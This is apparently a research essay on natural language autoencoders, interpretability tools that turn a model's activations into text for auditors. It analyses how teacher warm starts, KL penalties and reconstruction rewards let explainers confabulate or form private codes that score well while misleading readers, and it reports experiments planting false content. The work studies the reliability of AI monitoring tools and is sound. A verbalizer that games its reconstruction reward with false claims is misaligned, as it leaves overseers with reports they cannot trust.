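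The warm start may contribute to the false claims too. The essay *Interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable* notes that the supervised data may teach the verbalizer to confabulate, and that nobody knows how much of the confabulation comes from that data and how much from the reconstruction objective. In the Claude NLAs, the rate of verifiably false claims stayed roughly flat through reconstruction training, so the verbalizer was already making them at about that rate when that stage began. This suggests that the warm start is at least one of the causes.

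To limit the biases, the researchers drew about 95% of their warm-start corpus from pretraining-like data, the kind of documents on which language models first learn to predict text. The rest comes from transcripts of earlier Claude models. The researchers argue that ordinary documents contain no assistant persona for Claude to second-guess, so any biases are "perhaps more benign".

The argument has some merit, because Claude would have to guess why an assistant in a chat refused a request, and it would draw on its own ideas about how AI systems think. It has much less room to do this with an encyclopedia article. But the precaution doesn't affect the layout, the focus on genre or the attention to what comes next, which Claude applies to ordinary documents as readily as to chats. The focus on genre matters when an NLA describes a transcript as an evaluation.

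Auditors also use NLAs mainly on chats, where the verbalizer has had few supervised examples, so it has to describe an assistant's state in terms it learned elsewhere. It began as a copy of the target model, so it already encodes assumptions about assistants. Keeping the teacher's assumptions out of the warm start doesn't remove the ones the verbalizer started with.

No one seems to have published a comparison of warm starts on ordinary documents and on chats, so the benefit of the precaution is unmeasured. The four-topic dataset for Qwen3-8B instead takes all its texts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and its categories explicitly include the persona and the goal.

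### The paragraph about the final token

The rule about the last feature offers the best chance to separate the prompt's influence from the activation's, because several experiments are relevant to it. *Some observations about NLA explanations* reports the earliest, which deleted parts of the Gemma NLA's descriptions and measured how well the reconstructor could rebuild the activation from the rest. Deleting the first two paragraphs together raised the reconstruction error slightly, while deleting the last paragraph raised it much more. Replacing a paragraph with one from a random other description consistently raised the error more than deleting it.

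Researchers who trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B later kept only the last paragraph of each of Claude's texts for one warm start. After 540 rounds of reconstruction training, this NLA reached an FVE of 0.67, against 0.70 for an ordinary NLA that had trained for longer. The shorter training may explain some of the gap, so the other paragraphs may have contributed even less than 0.03.

Much of this must reflect the activation. The reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the source text did well without a teacher's description. In the Gemma data, activations at whole words were easy to reconstruct, and those at spaces and punctuation marks were hard. The proposed explanation is that a word such as "rhythmic" reveals much about what the model is processing, whereas a space can appear in almost any context.

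An experiment with length also supports this. A researcher who trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B penalized every token in a description. Under the heaviest penalty, the verbalizer usually wrote only the last few words of the input or the final token. It dropped the remarks about genre, which usually come first, and kept what helped the reconstructor most. If it had simply learned to stop early, it would have kept the genre remarks.

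This information sits in one paragraph because of the prompt. If Claude had spread it over the whole summary, deleting any single paragraph would presumably add less error. Some of the extra error may also arise because the reconstructor was trained only on texts that end with such a paragraph, so a description without one is unfamiliar. The paragraph's position seems to matter less, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that shuffling the bullet points in the Claude NLAs' descriptions lowered FVE only slightly.

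The last paragraph also covers more than the last token. The prompt instructs Claude to relate the end of the text to earlier patterns, and in the Joseon example the last paragraph quotes ten words of the passage and mentions the meeting. An NLA trained only on such paragraphs still learns to convey some of the topic and immediate context, so the FVE of 0.67 doesn't show that naming the last token is enough.

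The activation makes information about the end of the text valuable, and the prompt collects that information in one paragraph. To measure the two effects separately, one would remove the rule about the last feature from the teacher's prompt, train a new NLA, and repeat the deletions. If the damage were then spread across several paragraphs, the prompt would have caused the concentration. If the verbalizer still developed a paragraph about the final token, that would show reconstruction training can produce one without the rule.

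The rest of the description is more worrying for an auditor. The opening paragraphs have little effect on the reconstruction, so training does little to correct them, and the KL penalty discourages changes from what the verbalizer wrote after the warm start. A habit learned from the teacher can persist there while barely lowering the score.

### Knowledge, style and assumptions about how models think

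The teacher's knowledge of the world might affect what an explainer reports. Claude can identify "Jos" as the start of "Joseon". A small target model might not be able to, but the warm start would still train the verbalizer to supply the name. This should be a smaller problem when the teacher and target are close in ability, as Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are, than when the teacher is a frontier model and the target has seven billion parameters.

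No published run appears to have changed only the teacher. The nearest case is a small public release for a model about a quarter the size of Qwen2.5-7B. Its first warm start used 3,000 documents with texts written by Claude Haiku 4.5 and reached an FVE of about 0.05. A later one used 9,000 documents with texts written by DeepSeek V3 and reached 0.35. The threefold increase in data could account for the whole improvement. *Some observations about NLA explanations* judges the Claude NLAs' descriptions much better than those from open models, but suggests the cause is a more capable verbalizer or a different reinforcement-learning algorithm.

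Researchers know most about how the teacher affects style. Its layout persists, and the number of paragraphs changes with the number requested. Other experiments altered the prompt to plant sentences and sentiments, and a later section covers the results. Paraphrasing the Claude NLAs' descriptions or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, which suggests that reconstruction doesn't depend on the exact wording. To isolate the effect of style, a team could have a second model rewrite one teacher's texts in another layout without changing any claim, then train an NLA on each version.

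The assumptions in the prompt are the least tested of the three. The prompt treats an activation as a short list of features that can be named separately and that help to predict the next tokens. An activation might also hold content that matters only much later in the text, or that doesn't divide neatly into features. A direct test would use the same teacher and documents but ask for literal summaries in one run and imagined processing in the other, with equal lengths. If both resulting NLAs made the same claims about what the target model is doing, those claims would not depend on the leading prompt. If only the verbalizer trained on imagined processing made them, an auditor would have good reason to discount them.

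Each of these comparisons requires a second full training run, which is expensive for a frontier model but manageable for one the size of Qwen2.5-7B. Publishing the teacher's prompt and a large sample of its outputs costs much less. An auditor who finds a suspicious phrase in a report could search the sample and count how often the teacher used that phrase to describe texts that gave no reason for it.

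## What later training can remove from the warm start, and what it cannot

Reconstruction training will usually remove a habit that the verbalizer learned from its teacher only if dropping the habit raises the reward and the verbalizer sometimes writes without it. We can predict which habits meet both conditions from the training procedure.

### One training step

Most NLAs for open models use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that compares several outputs for the same input.

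1. The software draws a batch of activations, and the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* used 256 activations per step and eight descriptions of each.
2. The reconstructor turns each description $z$ into a vector $\hat{h}(z)$. The reward is minus the squared error, $r(h,z) = -\|h - \hat{h}(z)\|^2$. With vectors of length 1, as *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes, this is 0 for a perfect reconstruction, −2 for a vector at right angles to the original and −4 for one in the opposite direction.
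3. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and, in the usual version, divides by the group's standard deviation. It then adjusts the verbalizer so that descriptions with a positive result become more probable and those with a negative result less probable.
4. The reconstructor takes one step of ordinary regression on the same descriptions, with the original activations as targets.

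Suppose the activation comes from a news report about a Norwegian ferry, and the verbalizer writes four descriptions. The errors here are invented.

| Description | Reward | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|
| News report about a Danish ferry | −0.20 | +0.05 |
| News report about a ship | −0.24 | +0.01 |
| Text about transport | −0.26 | −0.01 |
| Recipe for fish soup | −0.30 | −0.05 |

The description with the wrong country gains the most because it brings the reconstructor closer to the activation than the accurate but vaguer descriptions do. "Norwegian ferry" might have scored even higher, but the verbalizer didn't produce it. The calculation doesn't compare descriptions with the source text.

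*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) includes a real example. The source text gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the NLA's description listed "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three names are wrong, but they convey that the text gives someone's real name, and two resemble the surname. When the researchers retrained NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims became more common as FVE rose, whereas the rate in the Claude NLAs had stayed roughly flat.

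### Reconstruction alone does not fix meaning

Take a trained NLA and a rule $\sigma$ that replaces every possible description with another, one-to-one, so that no two descriptions get the same replacement. Build a second verbalizer that writes $\sigma(z)$ wherever the first would write $z$, and a second reconstructor that answers $\sigma(z)$ with the vector the first gave for $z$. Then, for every activation and description,

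$$\|h - \hat{h}_{\text{new}}(\sigma(z))\|^2 = \|h - \hat{h}(z)\|^2$$

The two NLAs have the same loss and the same FVE. If $\sigma$ swaps the words "French" and "German", the second NLA outputs "German" for every activation where the first outputs "French", and we cannot determine from any reconstruction score which of them is right.

In practice, the version with the exchanged words is harder to learn. The reconstructor begins as a copy of the target model's lower layers, so it can already process English. The word "French" in its prompt should put it in a state somewhat like the target model's state when it processes French. The warm start strengthens such associations by training the reconstructor on summaries that are mostly accurate. The reconstructor would have to unlearn these associations to use the exchanged words, and until it did, the wrong word would usually produce a larger error.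 Consistent with this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the effect was noisy.

This protection is limited because the regression step fits the reconstructor to whatever the verbalizer writes. If the verbalizer writes "James" for any man with a short English name, the reconstructor can learn to map "James" to the average activation for such men. The name then stands for the whole category and would mislead a reader who takes it literally.

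*fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* found evidence of such codes in an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B. A judge model found no support in the source text for about 90% of the NLA's specific claims, such as names, numbers and quotations. Yet replacing these specifics with others of the same kind, such as Bing Maps with Stripe Payment, lowered FVE by 0.219 on average. Rewriting the topic and style while keeping the specifics lowered it by only 0.072. Some of the larger drop may come from new names that clash with the rest of the description, but the reconstructor was using details that were mostly false.

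The reward can also miss information that is true. Lek and colleagues show that, for vectors of length 1, the smallest expected error a reconstructor can achieve after reading $z$ is

$$2 - 2\|\mu(z)\|$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of all the activations that lead the verbalizer to write $z$. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions. But left and right average to zero, so the expected error is 2, the same as with no description at all. Real activations will rarely cancel so neatly. Still, a true statement earns reward only to the extent that it moves the average.

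Lek and colleagues therefore tried a reward that measures how much the description helps to remove noise added to the activation. In the "horizontal" example, this does reward the description. The share of unsupported text rose by up to 11 percentage points during training with the standard reward, but stayed near or below its level after the warm start with the new one. The new descriptions were about as useful as the standard ones for predicting facts about the text and the model's behaviour. Lek and colleagues kept the warm-started verbalizer and the KL penalty, so changing the reward can limit false claims without a new teacher. They caution that they can't attribute the whole improvement to the reward, because there were also differences in how they ran the models.

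### What the KL penalty preserves

The penalty makes the warm start more than a starting point. For a single activation, let $\pi_0(z)$ be the probability that the warm-started verbalizer writes description $z$, and $\pi(z)$ the probability after further training. If the reconstructor stays fixed, training tries to maximize

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}[r(z)] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(z)}{\pi_0(z)}\right]$$

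The second expectation is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets its price. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof of the solution. Define

$$\pi^*(z) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $r(z)$ and substituting the result into $J$ gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

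A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the best possible verbalizer is $\pi^*$. It multiplies the warm-start probability of each description by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as Bayes' rule, with $\pi_0$ as the prior and the reward as the evidence. For an NLA, the prior is what the verbalizer learned from its teacher, and the evidence is how well a description reconstructs the activation.

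For two descriptions of the same activation, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(z_1)}{\pi^*(z_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(z_1)}{\pi_0(z_2)} \cdot e^{(r(z_1) - r(z_2))/\beta}$$

Suppose the warm-started verbalizer can write either a true description or a false one, and writes the false one 99% of the time. The table shows how often it would write the true one at the optimum, depending on how much better the true one reconstructs the activation.

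| Reward advantage of the true description | Advantage if β = 0.01 | Share of true descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% |
| β | 0.01 | 2.7% |
| 2β | 0.02 | 6.9% |
| 4.6β | 0.046 | 50% |
| 9.2β | 0.092 | 99% |

Even odds require an advantage of about 4.6β, because the natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6. *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, a public training run by ceselder, used a β of 0.01 and reports that the average reward rose from −0.210 to about −0.10 over nearly 600 steps. At that β, the required advantage is about 0.046, which is over 40% of the whole improvement, or about ten percentage points of FVE, and correcting one name would rarely gain that much.

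However, the nominal β can be misleading when the software divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, because the penalty in units of the original reward is then β times that standard deviation. In the ferry example the standard deviation is 0.036, so a β of 0.01 acts like 0.00036, and an advantage of less than 0.002 is enough for even odds. Comparing β between two training recipes therefore requires checking whether each one divides rewards this way.

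If the true and false descriptions reconstruct equally well, the odds stay at 1 to 99 whatever the value of β. Such near-ties seem common. *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* added a reward for names and numbers that appear in the source text. Over 800 further steps, the share of names and numbers in the descriptions that matched the source rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while FVE went from 0.413 to 0.419. Much more accurate descriptions were therefore possible at almost the same FVE, but the standard reward had done little to favor them. The test covers one model and counts only exact matches, and the reconstructor kept adapting during those steps.

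### How far real training follows the formula

The formula is idealized because it assumes that the reconstructor stays fixed and that training reaches the optimum. In a real run, the reconstructor learns from whatever the verbalizer writes. At odds of 1 to 99, it trains on 99 false descriptions for every true one, so it may become better at using the false ones. This can give false descriptions an advantage even if they were initially tied with true ones.

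Training also stops after hundreds or a few thousand steps, well before the formula's optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. Even without the penalty, a briefly trained model may therefore keep much of the warm start.

Research on forgetting in language models supports this. GRPO is an on-policy method, meaning the model learns from its own current outputs rather than a fixed set of examples. On a science question-answering task, *RL's Razor* (2025) found that on-policy methods matched the performance of supervised fine-tuning with a much smaller KL divergence from the original model. One reason is that on-policy training can only reweight what the model already writes, while supervised examples can pull it towards text it would almost never produce.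 *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also measured smaller divergences with GRPO than with supervised training.

A small total divergence doesn't show that a particular habit survived. In *Retaining by Doing*, the correlation between KL divergence and the loss of other skills was only 0.52. In an NLA, raising the probability of one choice from 1% to 50% adds about 1.6 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), and a 150-token description contains many choices. To find out whether a suspicious phrase has become rarer, an auditor has to count it before and after training.

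### Token limits

According to the formula, a useless sentence should remain after training, because if a description reconstructs equally well with and without it, the odds between the two versions don't change. Competition for space removes such text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* capped descriptions at 150 tokens. Near that limit, a useless sentence takes the place of words that could reduce the reconstruction error, so leaving it out brings a higher reward.

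Some recipes charge for length directly. ceselder subtracted 0.01 from the reward for each token beyond 192, so eleven extra tokens cost as much as the entire run gained. The researcher who charged for every token in the Qwen3-8B descriptions also tried much lower rates, as *nla explanations can be shortened without harming* reports:

| Charge per token | Change in length | Change in FVE |
|---|---|---|
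| 0.001 | −28% | +0.007 |
| 0.002 | about −40% | −0.015 |

The author suggests that much of an ordinary description may be there only because it satisfies the KL penalty and nothing pushes the verbalizer to leave it out. Terser wording accounts for some of the reduction in length, but the experiment doesn't measure how much. The reconstructor accidentally stayed fixed in these runs, but two runs repeated with the error corrected gave similar results.

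A length penalty is an easy way to remove padding, but it also removes true statements that contribute little to reconstruction. A model's suspicion that it is being tested might make up a tiny part of an activation and still be the only thing an auditor wants to know. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* found that, even without a length penalty, information about a text's historical period and about methods for solving math problems became less recoverable after the first 100 steps, while reconstruction kept improving. The paper suggests that content more useful for reconstruction may have displaced it. A low penalty late in training, with a check on the claims an auditor cares about, seems safer than a high one throughout.

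### Descriptions too rare to reward

GRPO can reinforce a description only after the verbalizer has written it. If a kind of description has a probability of 0.001, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one is

$$1 - 0.999^8 \approx 0.008$$

or 0.8%. In a group of four it is 0.4%. In all the other groups, the verbalizer gets no direct evidence that this kind of description would have scored better.

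This matters more when the description suits few activations. With 256 groups of eight, the verbalizer writes 2,048 descriptions per step. A plainer style that works for any activation would appear about twice per step even at a probability of 0.001, and training could reinforce it quickly. At the same probability, a description that suits only 1% of activations, such as those from conversations in which the target model suspects it is being tested, would appear in a suitable place about ten times in 500 steps. At a probability of one in a million, it would probably never appear there in that many steps.

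These figures treat each kind of description separately, though in a real network, learning to name one kind of suspicion may make others more likely. Still, the calculation suggests that the warm start should contain some examples of every kind of statement an auditor hopes to see. Larger groups also help, but they require more sampling. If a kind of description has a probability of 0.001, a group needs 693 descriptions to have an even chance of containing one of that kind.

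### Which model the penalty refers to

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure the penalty from the warm-started verbalizer, while Chalnev measures it from the original Qwen3-8B, which doesn't receive the activation. Chalnev's choice replaces $\pi_0$ in the formula with the original model's probabilities, so the warm start no longer appears there. The warm start can still influence the result through the descriptions the verbalizer generates early on and through the reconstructor's learned tendencies, but the penalty no longer keeps the verbalizer close to it.

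This should make it easier to remove a teacher's habits. If the teacher always attributed hidden motives to the target model, the warm-started verbalizer would assign such claims high probability, and the penalty would discourage changes that remove them. The original model has no such bias, but it may assign higher probability to ordinary prose than to descriptions.

Using the original model as the reference also penalizes information about the activation. That model assigns a description the same probability whatever the activation is, so a verbalizer that adapts its text to the activation must depart from it. Averaged over activations, the penalty is at least β times the information, in nats, that the descriptions carry about them. A detail that rules out half of the remaining possibilities adds about 0.7β to this minimum. If the warm-started verbalizer is the reference instead, information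 it already conveyed adds no penalty.

Neither reference model favours truth as such. The original model may assign about equal probability to "Norwegian ferry" and "Danish ferry", which is much better for the true version than odds of 1 to 99. But only one country is right, so the many wrong answers together can still dominate if they reconstruct the activation equally well. The original model is the better reference for a team that distrusts its teacher's claims, if β is small enough for specific details to raise the overall reward. A team that trusts the claims and mainly wants to keep the format has more reason to use the warm-started verbalizer.

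A team can also restart from a later checkpoint and measure the penalty from there. If the rewards didn't change and each round were trained to its optimum, two rounds would have the same effect as one round with β halved. Restarting therefore reduces the influence of the original warm start even when the stated β is unchanged.

### Predictions for experiments

Constant filler should disappear when descriptions are close to the token limit. A sentence that is the same in every description gives the reconstructor no information, and the explainer can produce a description without it for any activation. In *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a planted sentence of this sort disappeared in under 100 steps. Filler should last much longer when the limit is far above the usual length. Very short formulas may also survive. "Final token", for example, takes up little room and probably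 helps the reconstructor find the most useful quotation.

Uninformative framing should mostly disappear too, as it did when the same researchers had the teacher work praise of Carthage into its texts. Framing should take longer to remove than a separate sentence, because the verbalizer has to learn another way to express the useful part. Framing should persist where it varies with the activation. For example, if a teacher describes only legal texts as tense, the word "tense" helps identify legal texts, so the verbalizer is rewarded for using it.

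False content should survive later training if it still identifies the activation. An NLA warm-started on false statements kept making them and reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary NLA. False content should persist less if the penalty is measured against the original model and training runs long enough. It should also persist less if the reconstructor is trained on accurate summaries and then frozen, because it then can't adapt to the verbalizer's errors. If false claims persisted just as much with a frozen reconstructor, reconstructor adaptation could not be what preserves them.

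## Testing persistence by planting known content

Researchers can test what survives reconstruction training by planting content in the teacher's texts that the target model's activations almost certainly don't contain. They then train an NLA on those texts and look for the planted content in its descriptions. Michael Zhang and Alex Turner did this in 2026 at MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, and their study produced the Carthage results mentioned earlier.

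### Changing only the teacher's texts

Zhang and Turner used Anthropic's released training code with its settings for Qwen2.5-7B. They made one significant change, using 20,000 web documents instead of 100,000. Each half of each NLA received one pass of supervised training, followed by about 780 steps of reconstruction training. A control NLA, trained with the unmodified teacher prompt, reached an FVE of 0.70. Anthropic got 0.75 for the same model, and Zhang and Turner attribute the gap to their smaller dataset.

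The other runs differed from the control only in the texts the teacher wrote, so any difference in results must come from those texts or from chance variation between training runs.

### A fixed sentence

In the simplest experiment, they added the same sentence to the end of every teacher text: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." This is a version of a line associated with the Roman senator Cato the Elder. Nobody holds this view today, so nobody could argue that the NLA had found it in Qwen. If they had planted a love of seafood, a critic might have argued that Qwen really does like seafood.

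After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added the sentence to its descriptions. After fewer than 100 steps of reconstruction training, about 12% of the run, the sentence had disappeared from all of them. Zhang and Turner attribute this to the 150-token limit on descriptions, which fits the previous section's prediction about constant filler.

The sentence's position may have made the test easier. In a later experiment, the teacher's instructions set a length of about 80 to 100 words, which fills most of the 150-token limit. If the texts were that long here too, a slightly wordier description would have hit the limit before it reached the sentence about Carthage. The verbalizer would then have accidentally left the sentence out of some descriptions, and training could have reinforced those descriptions. Putting the same sentence at the start of every text would make the test harder.

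### Praise woven into the descriptions

Zhang and Turner next asked the teacher, a Claude Sonnet model, to work a love of Carthage into its texts so seamlessly that it would be hard to remove. In one text, Claude compared the momentum of an unfinished list to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". The verbalizer soon stopped writing such comparisons. Carthage appeared in 9% of its descriptions after 100 steps and in only 0.6% after 200. At the end, 2 of 1,000 descriptions mentioned it, neither affectionately. One of these referred to Carthage College, which could be correct if the source text was about that college. Counting mentions of Carthage in the control's descriptions of the same texts would show how many to expect without planting.

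Zhang and Turner suspect that the limit on length was again responsible, since a metaphor takes more tokens than a plain statement. They add that many of Claude's metaphors were forced or made no sense. A bias that adds no length might last longer, such as a teacher's habit of writing "evasive" where "brief" would do.

### False statements

In the third experiment, the teacher first had to identify, as usual, the features a model would use to predict the next words. It then had to write nonsense that was related to those features but "100% false".

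One source text advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a kind of Latin American textile picture, and broke off at the word "wheat". Claude wrote that arpilleras came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century, that "wheat" ended a digression about Japanese pottery, and that "barley" would come next. Almost all of this is false, but the text does end with "wheat". Claude almost always quoted the end of the text correctly, even when it invented everything else.

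| Measure | Control | False teacher texts |
|---|---|---|
| FVE from the teacher's texts after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Verbalizer's training loss after the warm start | 1.39 | 1.43 |
| FVE after reconstruction training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reconstruction training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The first row is higher than the usual 0.3 to 0.4 after a warm start because the reconstructor read the teacher's own texts rather than the verbalizer's imitations of them.

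Reconstruction training almost closed the gap in FVE but left most of the gap in plausibility. The NLA that started from false texts improved unevenly in plausibility, and 99.3% of its claims were still implausible at the end. The control became less plausible over the same period. The finished NLAs would have seemed about equally good if compared by FVE alone.

Zhang and Turner couldn't explain why the verbalizer's loss was almost the same for both sets of texts. The loss may mostly measure how predictable the teacher's wording is, which would be similar for both sets because they share a format and end with a correct quotation. Measuring the loss again with the activations shuffled among the texts would show how much the activation helps for each set.

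### How Zhang and Turner scored the claims

The evaluation used descriptions of activations from 1,000 held-out texts. Claude Opus 4.8 received each text with its description and split the description into claims, roughly one or two per sentence. It scored each claim from 0 (fully false) to 1 (fully true), and was instructed to give partial credit generously. Nonsensical claims scored 0, and Claude skipped claims whose truth it could not determine.

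A claim is therefore "plausible" if it is true of the text. Zhang and Turner avoid "true" because it might suggest that the claim also matches what the target model was computing, which nobody can check.

The table below summarizes what the two NLAs wrote about one test text. The text recommends "Manual Resistance" exercises after a session on a training machine and breaks off at "a manual exer".

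| Part of the description | Control | False teacher texts |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Marketing for resistance-training equipment, aimed at elderly and disabled people | A book about designing exercise books for rehabilitation |
| Middle | An invented quotation that ends "requiring a lengthy exer" | An invented quotation that ends "a general exer" |
| End | "exer" breaks off mid-word and probably continues as "exercise routine" | "exer" is part of a cut-off word and needs a word like "routine" after it |

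Both descriptions have roughly the right subject and the right final token but get almost all the details wrong. Zhang and Claude Opus 4.8 each judged the control's description more likely, but the difference is much smaller than one would expect given that one NLA began with accurate texts and the other with false ones.

The example also raises a question about the scores, because the false-text NLA correctly identifies "exer" as a cut-off word. If a typical description made six claims and one was correct in this way, about 17% of claims would be plausible, far above the reported 0.7%. Either most descriptions combine the right word with something false, as Claude did with "wheat" and Japanese pottery, or the judge scored the claims too low. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, points out that the study doesn't address whether a language model is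 a valid judge of plausibility. A simple check would be to have people score a few hundred of the same claims.

Even a perfect judge's plausibility ratings would not fully measure how much information the descriptions carry. For example, a claim about "wheat" and Japanese pottery counts as false, but it still gives the reconstructor the correct final word. Because the 0.7% is a share of claims, it doesn't show that the descriptions contain almost no correct information.

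### Why false descriptions reconstruct so well

Zhang and Turner offer two explanations, one of which is that a few true items, above all the final token, are enough to rebuild most of the activation. The experiments on the last paragraph of a description, covered earlier, support this.

The warm-start figures count against the simplest version of this explanation. The teacher's false texts almost always quoted the correct final word, but the reconstructor reached only 0.33 from them, so naming that word can't explain the later 0.68 unless something else also changed. The reconstructor trained for another 780 steps and may have become better at using the word, or the verbalizer may have started to convey more than its teacher had. In the exercise example, the invented quotations imitate the phrase around the final token, which gives the reconstructor more than one word to use.

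The other explanation is that the false claims vary with the text in a way the reconstructor can learn. Zhang and Turner compare this to subliminal learning, in which a language model told to prefer a certain animal also generates certain numbers more often, and a second model trained on those numbers acquires the same preference. Similarly, Claude might produce different kinds of falsehood for different kinds of text, and the reconstructor could infer the text from the falsehood.

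The prompt's wording suggests a simpler explanation. Zhang and Turner asked for nonsense related to the real features, so many of the false claims plainly reveal the subject, as the one about Portuguese arpilleras does. A reconstructor could use those clues without learning any hidden pattern.

Other studies have found evidence for both routes in different NLAs. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), an audit of the reconstruction test, concludes that models pass it by conveying the gist and by using private codes. Denamganaï tested Anthropic's released NLAs for private codes by giving one NLA's descriptions to another's reconstructor. The task was to distinguish a true account of a conversation from slightly altered ones. On descriptions from the Qwen2.5-7B NLA, the reconstructor for Gemma-3-12B gained as much as Qwen's own, so a private code doesn't seem to matter there. On Gemma's descriptions,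 Gemma's own reconstructor had an advantage, but only when the accounts kept their original wording.

Both of those NLAs had an ordinary warm start. A private code seems more likely when the reconstructor has learned from false texts, but nobody has tried the swap in that case.

### A run that would separate the explanations

A team could test the two explanations on the finished false-text NLA without any further reinforcement learning. It would collect a large set of descriptions and make two edited copies:

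- **Endings kept:** the final word and any quotation containing it stay, and every other claim comes from the description of an unrelated text.
- **Claims kept:** the claims stay, and the final word and its quotations come from the description of an unrelated text.

The team would then train a new reconstructor on each copy and a third on the unedited descriptions. It shouldn't reuse the existing reconstructor, because the score might fall just because the edited descriptions are unfamiliar to it. If the final token accounts for most of the score, the copy with its endings kept should come close to 0.68 and the other copy should score much lower. If the related falsehoods account for most of it, the scores should be the other way round. Two moderate drops would mean both contribute.

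To distinguish ordinary gist from a private code, the team could train another reconstructor only on accurate summaries, then run it on the unedited descriptions. This reconstructor could use a plain mention of arpilleras but would not have learned a code. A low score could therefore suggest a private code, but it could also occur because false descriptions are unfamiliar to this reconstructor.

Editing finished descriptions gives the verbalizer no chance to adapt. If the whole experiment were repeated with a teacher that also gets the final word wrong, reconstruction training could teach the verbalizer to name the final token anyway, and a high FVE at the end would then be hard to interpret.

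### A warm start on quotations

In the comments on the study, a reader asked what would happen if the warm start used the end of each text, with no teacher. The reply describes two new NLAs, a baseline with ordinary teacher texts and one that learned to quote the last 64 tokens before the activation.

The reconstructor reached an FVE of 0.81 when given the exact 64 tokens. But the verbalizer recovered those tokens poorly, so after the warm start the full pass from activation to text and back scored only 0.19, compared with 0.35 for the baseline. After reconstruction training, the quoting NLA reached 0.67, which the reply calls indistinguishable from the baseline.

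The two NLAs still wrote very different things. One test text was a passage from Aristophanes about learning from one's enemies that broke off at "it will be better for". The quoting NLA wrote a paragraph in the style of an old treatise on friendship that ended with "It will be better for". This matched the tone and the last phrase but got the theme wrong. For a page of paleo diet recipes, it wrote about a paleo cookbook and again ended on the right token.

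This is close to the comparison needed to test Chalnev's conjecture, because one warm start taught description and the other taught quotation, while the later training was the same. Each NLA kept the form its warm start had taught, as the conjecture predicts. The reply calls the run a quick experiment and expresses low confidence in it.

The new baseline in the follow-up apparently finished near 0.67, although the same recipe had given 0.70 before. Randomness in training is a possible reason, according to the reply. That 0.03 difference between two ordinary runs would be larger than the 0.02 difference between the control and the false-text NLA, so the study doesn't show that false texts lower FVE.

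### Limits and partial replications

Zhang and Turner caution that they tested only one fairly small, dated target model and trained on relatively little data. The teacher was also meant to write false text, but some of what it wrote was true. For example, when writing about a thesaurus of Beethoven studies, it correctly described the source as a library reference tool.

Their control was also far less accurate than the NLA that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for Claude Opus 4.6, where 64% of claims about themes were plausible even though its FVE was only 0.61. The control's accuracy was only 7.6%, so false teacher texts could not lower it much. They could do much more damage to an NLA that usually gets the theme right. A more capable verbalizer might also write true alternatives more often, which would give reconstruction training more to reinforce. Testing these possibilities would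 require a run on a larger model.

Nobody appears to have repeated the planting experiments, but there is independent evidence about ordinary NLAs. Lek and colleagues examined the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 92.6% of the NLA's assertions. In Zhang and Turner's control, 92.4% of claims were implausible. The two figures come from different judges and different texts, so the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that the smaller dataset isn't the main reason for the control's low plausibility. Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs with an open Qwen model as the teacher, so the rise in unsupported claims during training is not specific to texts written by Claude.

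*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* seems to show the opposite. It reports that every evaluation, including the accuracy of claims about the text, improved in the first 100 steps of reconstruction training. Its judge ignored predictions about what comes next, which might have made the descriptions look better, but Lek and colleagues ignored such predictions too and still found a decline. The studies also differ in their target models, teachers and test texts. Scoring one set of saved checkpoints by all three methods would show how much of the disagreement comes from the scoring.

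### A planting procedure

A team that trains its own NLA can plant content to find out which of the teacher's habits will last. The procedure has five steps.

1. **Choose a marker that almost never occurs naturally.** Count it first in descriptions from an NLA trained on unmodified texts. Set aside some texts that really do mention the marker, to check that the trained explainer can still report it when it should.
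2. **Plant the marker in several forms, with a separate training run for each.** The table below gives four.
3. **Check the verbalizer after the warm start.** If it never learned to write the marker, the marker's absence at the end means nothing.
4. **Measure at every checkpoint, on the same texts each time.** Mentions of Carthage fell from 9% to 0.6% in 100 steps, so a few widely spaced measurements could miss the whole process.
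5. **Repeat each run with several random seeds.** *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* used three for each variant, and one of its evaluations varied so much between seeds that the researchers did not use it to compare variants.

| Form | Change to the teacher's texts | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | The same sentence opens every text | Disappears early if descriptions are near the token limit |
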